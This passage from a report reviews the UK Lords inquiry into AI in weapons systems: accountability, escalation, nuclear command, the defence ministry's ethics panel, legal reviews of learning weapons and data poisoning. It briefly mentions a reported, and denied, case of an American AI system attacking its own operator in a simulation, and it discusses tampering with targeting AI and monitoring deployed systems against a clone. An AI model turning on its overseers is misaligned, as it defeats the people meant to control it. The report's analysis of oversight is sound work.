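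The example also assumes that the 1% stays at 1% in combat, and several witnesses thought it would not. Ovink said that a system can behave unpredictably when the place of use differs from the test, and that a few stickers can make a driverless car misread a stop sign. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer at the University of Buckingham, imagined a weapon that recognises a tank by its grey colour, large turret and radio signature. He said he would defeat it by painting his turret pink. He also worried about weapons that learn in the field. If a commander sends out two on a Tuesday and one goes behind a hill, he said, they will be different machines by Wednesday, and the commander may not know which received the latest software.

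Dear said that enemies use camouflage and misinformation to deceive human operators too, and that engineers were building defences against this. That is true, but a trick that fools one machine will probably fool every machine running the same software, even though it may not fool every soldier. Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute told the committee that AI makes mistakes, as humans do, but on a much larger scale. Dear's testers would at least have to repeat their comparison whenever the enemy changed its methods.

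### Who answers for a mistake

Taddeo's main concern was responsibility. She told the committee that to hold someone responsible for an act of war, one must trace the outcome back to that person's intention. She said AI is not predictable enough for this, and large, changing teams of engineers build it, so a system may kill someone without any designer, developer or user having intended it. She called this a responsibility gap. Lord Lisvane asked whether better knowledge of the systems would allow less caution. She thought it would not, because the unpredictability is intrinsic to the technology.

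Lubell thought people had made the problem look harder than it is. He told the committee that the state is always responsible, and that investigators should proceed as they would with any weapon. If the commander misused it, the commander is responsible. If a wire came loose, there are established ways to deal with that. If the fault lies in the software and nobody can explain it, the army must withdraw the weapon, and anyone who knowingly keeps using it is accountable for what follows.

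This procedure works better for the second unlawful strike than for the first. Hinds pointed out that most legal systems require intent before they convict an individual, and a machine that keeps learning may, without malfunctioning, produce a result that no one intended. State responsibility covers the first strike, but it does not put any individual on trial. Hinds mentioned a proposal to deem certain people responsible in advance, though she left open whether that would be fair or whether soldiers would accept it.

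People's decisions can be hard to explain too. Sir Lawrence Freedman, the historian of war, told the committee about a Royal Navy officer in the 1991 Gulf War who had to decide whether an object flying towards an American ship was a missile or an airliner. He correctly judged it a missile, but at first nobody could work out how he knew. They later found that the radar trace had begun at the shore, whereas an airliner's would have started farther away. Freedman thought new technology could pick up this kind of clue. But a court could have questioned the officer and, if he had been wrong and reckless, punished him.

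### Speed and escalation

An error-rate test covers one decision at a time, but the witnesses also worried about what happens when both sides use fast machines. Dear compared war with finance, where computers trade in about four thousandths of a second. Markets guard against runaway errors with a "speed bump", a short delay that other machines oversee. Dear expected armies to do something similar, using AI to guard against errors by other AI, and predicted that the number of military "flash crashes" would stay roughly the same.

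He offered little evidence for the prediction, and he identified the weakness in the comparison with financial trading. A one-millisecond delay is said to cost a trader hundreds of millions of dollars a year if competitors don't have the same delay. A regulator can impose the delay on the whole market, but nobody can impose it on an enemy.

Lisvane suggested that good intelligence about an adversary's AI might restrain escalation. Payne agreed that it could, but cited a war game by RAND in the United States in which teams of humans and machines faced each other and neither side knew how much of its decision-making the other had automated. Each felt it had to strike first, and the conflict escalated rapidly. One tabletop exercise is weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the danger it illustrates can arise without any machine malfunctioning.

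Black said that states must now work out how their rivals' machines will shape those rivals' decisions. He added that most theories of deterrence come from the Cold War, when two blocs of humans faced each other. He thought AI might also help a state better understand how an adversary thinks.

Freedman was calmer. He reminded the committee that much escalation is deliberate, because a country that is losing may choose to raise the stakes. Inadvertent escalation comes from confusion or planted information, and on the whole new technology has left commanders better informed. He worried more about the old belief in a decisive first blow. Many people had expected a crippling cyberattack when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia attempted one, but it failed because the defenders had prepared. Freedman would let machines run defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which has seconds to choose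 which rockets to intercept, but he would keep humans involved in any decision to take the initiative.

Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, told the committee that individual autonomous weapons have a long history, but that handing an entire command and control system to an algorithm would be "a qualitatively different thing". He could still imagine doing so for defence against ballistic missiles, but not for Britain's own nuclear weapons.

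### AI in nuclear command

The witnesses largely agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Payne noted that an intercontinental missile is in flight for about 20 minutes, which leaves some time for human control. Sedwill insisted on "positive political control, not just positive human control", and pointed to the letters that each new prime minister writes to the submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed. But he saw a proper role for AI in making the weapons more accurate and reliable.

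The committee went further than Sedwill and wanted a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Ministers instead relied on their existing promise to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times. This promise is much narrower than a ban, because the government would keep it as long as the prime minister took the decision, even if software filtered the radar warnings, estimated the enemy's intentions and ranked the possible responses.

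The committee's fears were about this earlier stage. Freedman described politicians under pressure making a deliberate choice based on false information, and Taddeo warned that people under stress tend to accept a computer's answer uncritically. A complete ban, however, might rule out software that catches false alarms, and it would have to define where ordinary computing ends and AI begins. A stronger promise short of a ban was possible, for example that no warning would reach the prime minister based on AI alone.

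### Human control and the ministry's reply

People chose the terms "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human involvement" for different reasons. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the committee that Article 36 had coined the first, and that its supporters added "meaningful" because a supervisor who merely watches may defer to the machine. Some states dislike the word "control", fearing that it means steering the weapon at every moment. Boulanin thought a commander could also exercise control by letting a weapon loiter for ten minutes instead of three hours, fencing off the area, or keeping someone ready to intervene.

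Payne was more sceptical. He called meaningful human control "the last trench-line" in a long retreat from having a person take each decision, and doubted that anyone could write a simple guide to when to insist on it.

In February 2024, the UK Government combined the two phrases, promising meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". The table lists its replies on human control, international humanitarian law and nuclear command.

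| No. | The committee | The government |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The right degree of human control is hard to define and depends on the system, the operator's training, and where and for how long the weapon is used. | Context matters: a weapon at sea may warrant more autonomy than one in a city. |
| 11 | Embed human control at every stage, particularly in selecting and attacking targets. | Already committed to this across a system's whole life. |
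| 18 | AI in nuclear command could shorten decisions and be open to hacking or poisoned data. | Humans must stay in control. |
| 19 | Lead international efforts to prohibit it. | No commitment to remove AI; human political control will remain. |
| 20 | Witnesses had significant concerns about whether weapons that use AI for targeting can comply with IHL. | "Wholly agrees" that its weapons must be used lawfully. |
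| 21 | Demonstrate that such weapons will be under enough human control to comply. | Listed controls before, during and after use, from testing to investigations. |
| 23 | Accountability cannot pass to a machine. | Entirely agreed. |
| 24 | Build meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon deployed, so that a human is clearly accountable. | Already committed; accountability runs through safety duty-holders and the chain of command. |

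Ministers accepted nearly every principle on this question but set no minimum level of human control. Like Paul Lincoln at the final hearing, they counted a system's design as human involvement, along with every later point at which qualified people "influence, direct or limit" it. A weapon could therefore satisfy the policy even if nobody could stop a particular attack, although the committee had singled out the moment when a target is selected and attacked. This flexibility makes sense for a ship under missile attack, but ministers did not say how much control a weapon used in a city would need.

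The policy is also compatible with Dear's position. If a machine outperformed soldiers in tests, people had set its limits, and a commander answered for its use, the reply would not clearly forbid letting it attack. But ministers did not adopt his standard, so they have not said how much better than a soldier the machine would have to be.

The government that gave these answers left office in July 2024. Nothing agreed at the UN conference of November 2026 obliges Britain to go further on human control than its position of February 2024. Those talks concern conventional weapons, so they could not have produced the prohibition on AI in nuclear command that the committee wanted.

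## Whether the Ministry of Defence could check its own systems

Ministers responded to many of the committee's fears about unlawful or unreliable weapons by citing the Ministry of Defence's own checks. They said the ministry would review each weapon's legality, test it, train its operators and take outside advice on ethics. The committee wanted to know how well these checks would work for software that learns, and how much of the process outsiders could see.

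### The ethics panel

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel first met in March 2021. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), it was to offer "honest and open advice and scrutiny", settle into quarterly meetings and have no formal decision-making power. The ministry did not disclose the panel's existence for another fifteen months.

On 27 April 2023, Lord Browne, the former Defence Secretary, questioned Mariarosaria Taddeo, a member of the panel that advised the Ministry of Defence. The exchange appears in the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). He asked whether anyone had checked members' interests, whether the ministry funded any of the academics, and why he could find nothing about the panel's advice. Taddeo had played no part in choosing the members. She volunteered that the ministry's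 research laboratory funded some of her own work. She thought it right to mix people with different interests, if the panel was balanced and independent. But she agreed that the panel should be more open, and said this came up whenever it met.

That August, Drone Wars UK published panel papers it had obtained through a freedom of information request. The group's *Military AI* (2023) reported that independent members had repeatedly pressed for openness while the ministry refused to publish the minutes.

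Browne also saw an inconsistency in the ministry's 2022 policy paper. The panel was supposed to advise on safe and responsible AI, yet it had taken no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. Taddeo disagreed that this was a contradiction. The panel's job, Taddeo said, had been to comment on drafts of the ethical principles, and setting autonomous weapons aside had kept that topic from dominating a much wider debate. This explanation is reasonable, but the ethics advisers had still not examined the weapons that most worried the committee.

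Taddeo wanted a separate board "with a stick", able to veto or review operations. She also wanted outside experts to help turn the principles into working rules, because practitioners might reduce them to simple measures and miss cases where two principles conflict. Browne asked whether an independent body should review how the ministry applied its principles and report publicly. Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute both said yes.

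Paul Lincoln, the Second Permanent Secretary, chaired the panel. He told the committee on 7 September that he was also accountable to ministers for carrying out the defence AI strategy. The panel's members could therefore advise someone with the power to act, but the official whose work they were meant to challenge ran their meetings.

The committee said it had not yet found the transparency that the government claimed. In reply, the UK Government promised to publish the AI Ethics Advisory Panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes from its first six meetings. The ministry did so, and the chair said in February 2025 that publication would continue routinely, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2025). The members listed by the Ministry of Defence (2024) included an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems. By December 2025, Richard Moyes,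 who had urged the committee to support a treaty, was also a member.

The panel held its eleventh meeting on 3 December 2025, ten months after the tenth. If it had met quarterly, it would have held about twenty meetings by then. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that a reorganisation had left it unclear who would chair the panel in future, and that members asked to meet more often. Members also discussed AI software that helps people choose targets, a subject much closer to the committee's concerns than the panel's early work.

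That meeting may have been the panel's last. Drone Wars UK reported in autumn 2026, in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, that the Ministry of Defence had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". The ministry's website still described the panel as current in August 2026, but the page also named the Second Permanent Secretary as chair, so it may have been out of date.

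### Article 36 reviews and weapons that learn

At the final hearing, Lord Hamilton asked what the ministry would do if an AI system attacked its own operator in a simulator. Newspapers had reported that an American system did this, which the Americans denied. Lincoln replied, "Although this is a novel technology, our approach is not novel." A new system needs a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that it is safe to use), and it goes through trials and an Article 36 review.

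Lord Clement-Jones was surprised, because the ministry had heavily emphasised its ethical principles for AI. He asked whether AI weapons faced no extra assessment. Lincoln said the procedures stay the same, but the principles add things to look for, such as bias. This position is coherent, but it works only if procedures designed for guns and missiles can find the faults that AI has.

In an Article 36 review, lawyers and other staff at the ministry's doctrine centre in Shrivenham check whether a weapon is legal and whether it can do what its designers intended. No weapon may enter service without a review. Blanchard pointed out that a weapon can pass and still be used unlawfully, because a pass shows only that the weapon is not inherently unlawful.

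The result of a legal review holds only while the weapon stays as it was when the lawyers examined it. A software update may add new functions, and a system that keeps learning may change without any update. Blanchard said the US Department of Defense requires a new review after a "substantial" change but has not defined the word. Lincoln said a weapon would go back for review if machine learning led it to do something substantially different. But somebody would have to notice the difference, and each day's change could be too small to count as substantial, even if after a month the weapon behaved quite differently from the one that passed. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, said the ministry was looking at how to assess weapons in the field, but was "probably not there yet".

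The ministry could avoid the problem by not letting weapons learn after deployment. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch AI researcher, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 25 May that developers should select and check all the training data themselves. A system that stopped learning at deployment would remain as it was when reviewed until its next update, but it could not adapt if an enemy changed tactics.

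Browne asked whether a "black box", a system whose makers do not understand how it works inside, could pass a review. Lincoln said people must understand how a system operates and show that it is reliable. This suggests that a black box would fail, but he did not say so. Browne also asked when Britain would go back to publishing the results of reviews. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, said publication was subject to national security.

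### Training data and testing

Copinger-Symes explained how training data can mislead a system. Developers can train a system to recognise cats using pictures from the whole internet, but for an enemy tank they have only what British forces and intelligence have gathered, perhaps mostly pictures of tanks against dark green European countryside. The system may learn to rely partly on the green background and then miss the same tank in a desert. If the test pictures come from the same collection, it will pass the test anyway.

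The ministry's remedy is synthetic data, artificial examples added to the real ones. Copinger-Symes thought generative AI could turn a picture of a tank into versions with many landscapes and types of camouflage. Browne objected that people create synthetic data too, and that a generative model may carry over biases from its own training. Copinger-Symes conceded that eliminating bias was impossible and that developers could control only for biases they knew about, which limits synthetic data to filling gaps they have noticed.

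Muffy Calder, the Glasgow computer scientist, said that developers test the AI component against examples with known correct answers and also test the larger system that contains it. Even then, she said, "we just do not know" how a system will behave until someone deploys it in the real world. Van Diggelen recommended red teaming, in which people outside the development team look for situations the developers missed.

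Gopal Ramchurn, professor of AI at Southampton, said existing tests do not suit AI that works alongside people, because those tests cannot account for unpredictable human behaviour. He blamed human error for crashes in the Watchkeeper drone programme. The committee therefore wanted operators to have enough training to understand a system's limits and override it.

An American strike in 2026 suggests why it matters whether the ministry can check its own systems. On 28 February, a missile killed at least 157 people at a school in Minab, Iran, that had once been part of a neighbouring military site. Drone Wars UK relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which anonymous officials said some American staff had expected Maven, their AI targeting system, to flag out-of-date intelligence. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by then, so the cause is not settled. If the officials are right,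 staff were relying on Maven for a check it did not reliably make.

### Tampering and the monitored twin

An enemy may also tamper with a system. Ramchurn warned that a system trained on corrupted data might mistake a child with a toy gun for a terrorist. Greater transparency would help inspectors find such faults, but it could help an attacker too. Calder said that summarising what a black box does can give "the game away to the adversary", who can then poison the data. Inspectors may therefore need to see details that the ministry cannot safely publish.

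Taddeo was most worried about subtle tampering, in which an attacker changes a system's behaviour enough to benefit but too little for its users to notice in time. She proposed running two copies of each system, one in the field and a clone under controlled conditions. If their behaviour differed too much, the monitors would flag it. Baroness Doocey was not sure she agreed. Taddeo accepted that the method would be costly, and that for some weapons a warning after launch would come too late, though it could still stop the next launch.

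The clone may also diverge from the deployed system without any tampering if the two receive different sensor data, while a clever disguise may fool both if they receive the same data. Still, comparing them would give the ministry a measurable sign that a learning weapon had changed, which it had lacked for deciding when to repeat an Article 36 review.

### Staff, money and public scrutiny

All these checks need people who can find faults in a supplier's software. Lincoln told Doocey that the ministry might pay AI specialists half or less of what they could earn in the private sector, even with a new pay framework that added about 10%. He had no figures for how many left. Copinger-Symes did not mind if many left after five or seven years, because industry would still benefit from their skills. That may be good for the country, but it does not help the ministry check software from the companies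 they join.

Lincoln also said that a new commercial process had cut the average time to agree a contract from about 240 days to 120, and that he wanted to cut it much further. Faster contracting matters when software soon goes out of date, and it makes the ministry an easier customer for small companies, but it also gives the ministry's few specialists less time to examine what they are buying.

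Parliament could not tell how much the ministry spent on AI, because there were no published figures. Ministers replied that AI is usually one part of a larger system, and compared working out the spending to putting a price on the AI in a smartphone.

The ministry also had not asked the public what it would accept. The committee wanted the government to seek "public confidence and democratic endorsement", according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. When Clement-Jones asked Cartlidge how he knew what the public would support, the minister pointed to general elections. Lord Lisvane would not let him "get away with" implying that an election result authorises every policy that follows. Browne suggested copying bioethics, where researchers studied the ethics alongside the science and regulators eventually emerged. Ramchurn agreed, and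 his main recommendation was to fund a body to lead a national conversation.

### The government's replies

Ministers often described existing work without saying whether they accepted a recommendation. The table sorts their replies by what they undertook to do.

| Reply | No. | The committee | The government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 12 | Train operators to understand and override AWS. | Agreed, and is exploring licences and regular recertification. |
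| Accepted | 33 | Extend the ethics panel's remit to AWS and armed conflict. | Said the panel's terms already covered both. |
| In part | 6, 7 | Good training data is scarce. Fund it, share it with allies, and audit and independently certify it. | Is pursuing data-sharing and inspection of suppliers' models. No promise of independent certification. |
| In part | 15 | Do more to protect British systems from interference and to counter enemy AWS. | "Significant work is underway." |
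| In part | 22 | Show Parliament that Article 36 reviews work for weapons that learn, with thresholds for a new review. | Would review again after "material changes". Set no threshold. |
| In part | 30, 31 | Solve the pay problem, perhaps with new pay scales or secondments. | Is exploring allowances and exchanges with industry. No new pay scales. |
| In part | 32 | Publish the ethics panel's papers and an annual transparency report. | Promised terms, membership and minutes. Was considering regular reports. |
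| In part | 34 | Give Parliament enough time and information to scrutinise AI policy. | Would share suitable information. No promise of time. |
| In part | 35 | Engage the public on AWS and put ethics at the heart of policy. | Agreed on ethics, but said public consultation was not widespread practice in defence. |
| Declined | 1, 2 | Publish annual spending on AI in defence. | Too difficult for now, but is exploring ways to give a better picture. |

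In *Proceed in Harmony*, Drone Wars UK welcomed the ministry's admission that Article 36 reviews would have to adapt, but called the response "a public relations document" that restated existing plans. The table largely supports this complaint, since even the two accepted recommendations matched what ministers said they were already doing. On publishing the ethics panel's minutes, the hearings may have achieved more than the recommendation did. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), the ministry already wanted to publish them that September, before the committee reported but five months after Browne had complained about the secrecy.

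### New rules and faster buying, 2024 to 2026

The response promised detailed rules, which the ministry published later in 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, or JSP 936. Seventeen defence organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have since each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. Each officer submits an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, on whether the organisation follows the ministry's AI policies and principles. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, cited the rules in October 2025 when an MP asked what ethical framework governed military AI (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025).

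The same month, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised the officers' statements. It described the work as at "a formative stage", and said only that over half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. The most significant challenge was finding enough qualified and experienced people, as the committee had warned two years earlier. The report is candid, but the officers assess their own organisations and do not certify individual systems. This is still far from the independent board with a veto that Taddeo wanted.

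The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for much greater use of AI, and the ministry has sped up its buying. Since April 2026, it has used a three-month fast-track process for software and AI, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Drone Wars UK reported that a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development is also exempt from standard financial and procedural controls. The ministry must still review new weapons under its treaty obligations, but such exemptions put more pressure on the people who do the reviews.

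MPs have had trouble following this work too. Lewis's *Defence Ministry Defence Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an exchange in which Emma Lewell-Buck, speaking for a Commons defence sub-committee, said the sub-committee still had no clear picture of what the ministry was doing with AI.

The Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* lists over £200 million for AI and £1.8 billion for the "digital targeting web", a network that will gather data from sensors, rank targets and assign them to weapons. These sums come from the Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 and do not show what the ministry spends on AI each year. The ministry finds that total hard to calculate, and the targeting web illustrates why. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the 2025 review, told MPs that nobody could manage the web without AI, yet the ministry lists the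 web's cost separately from the £200 million.
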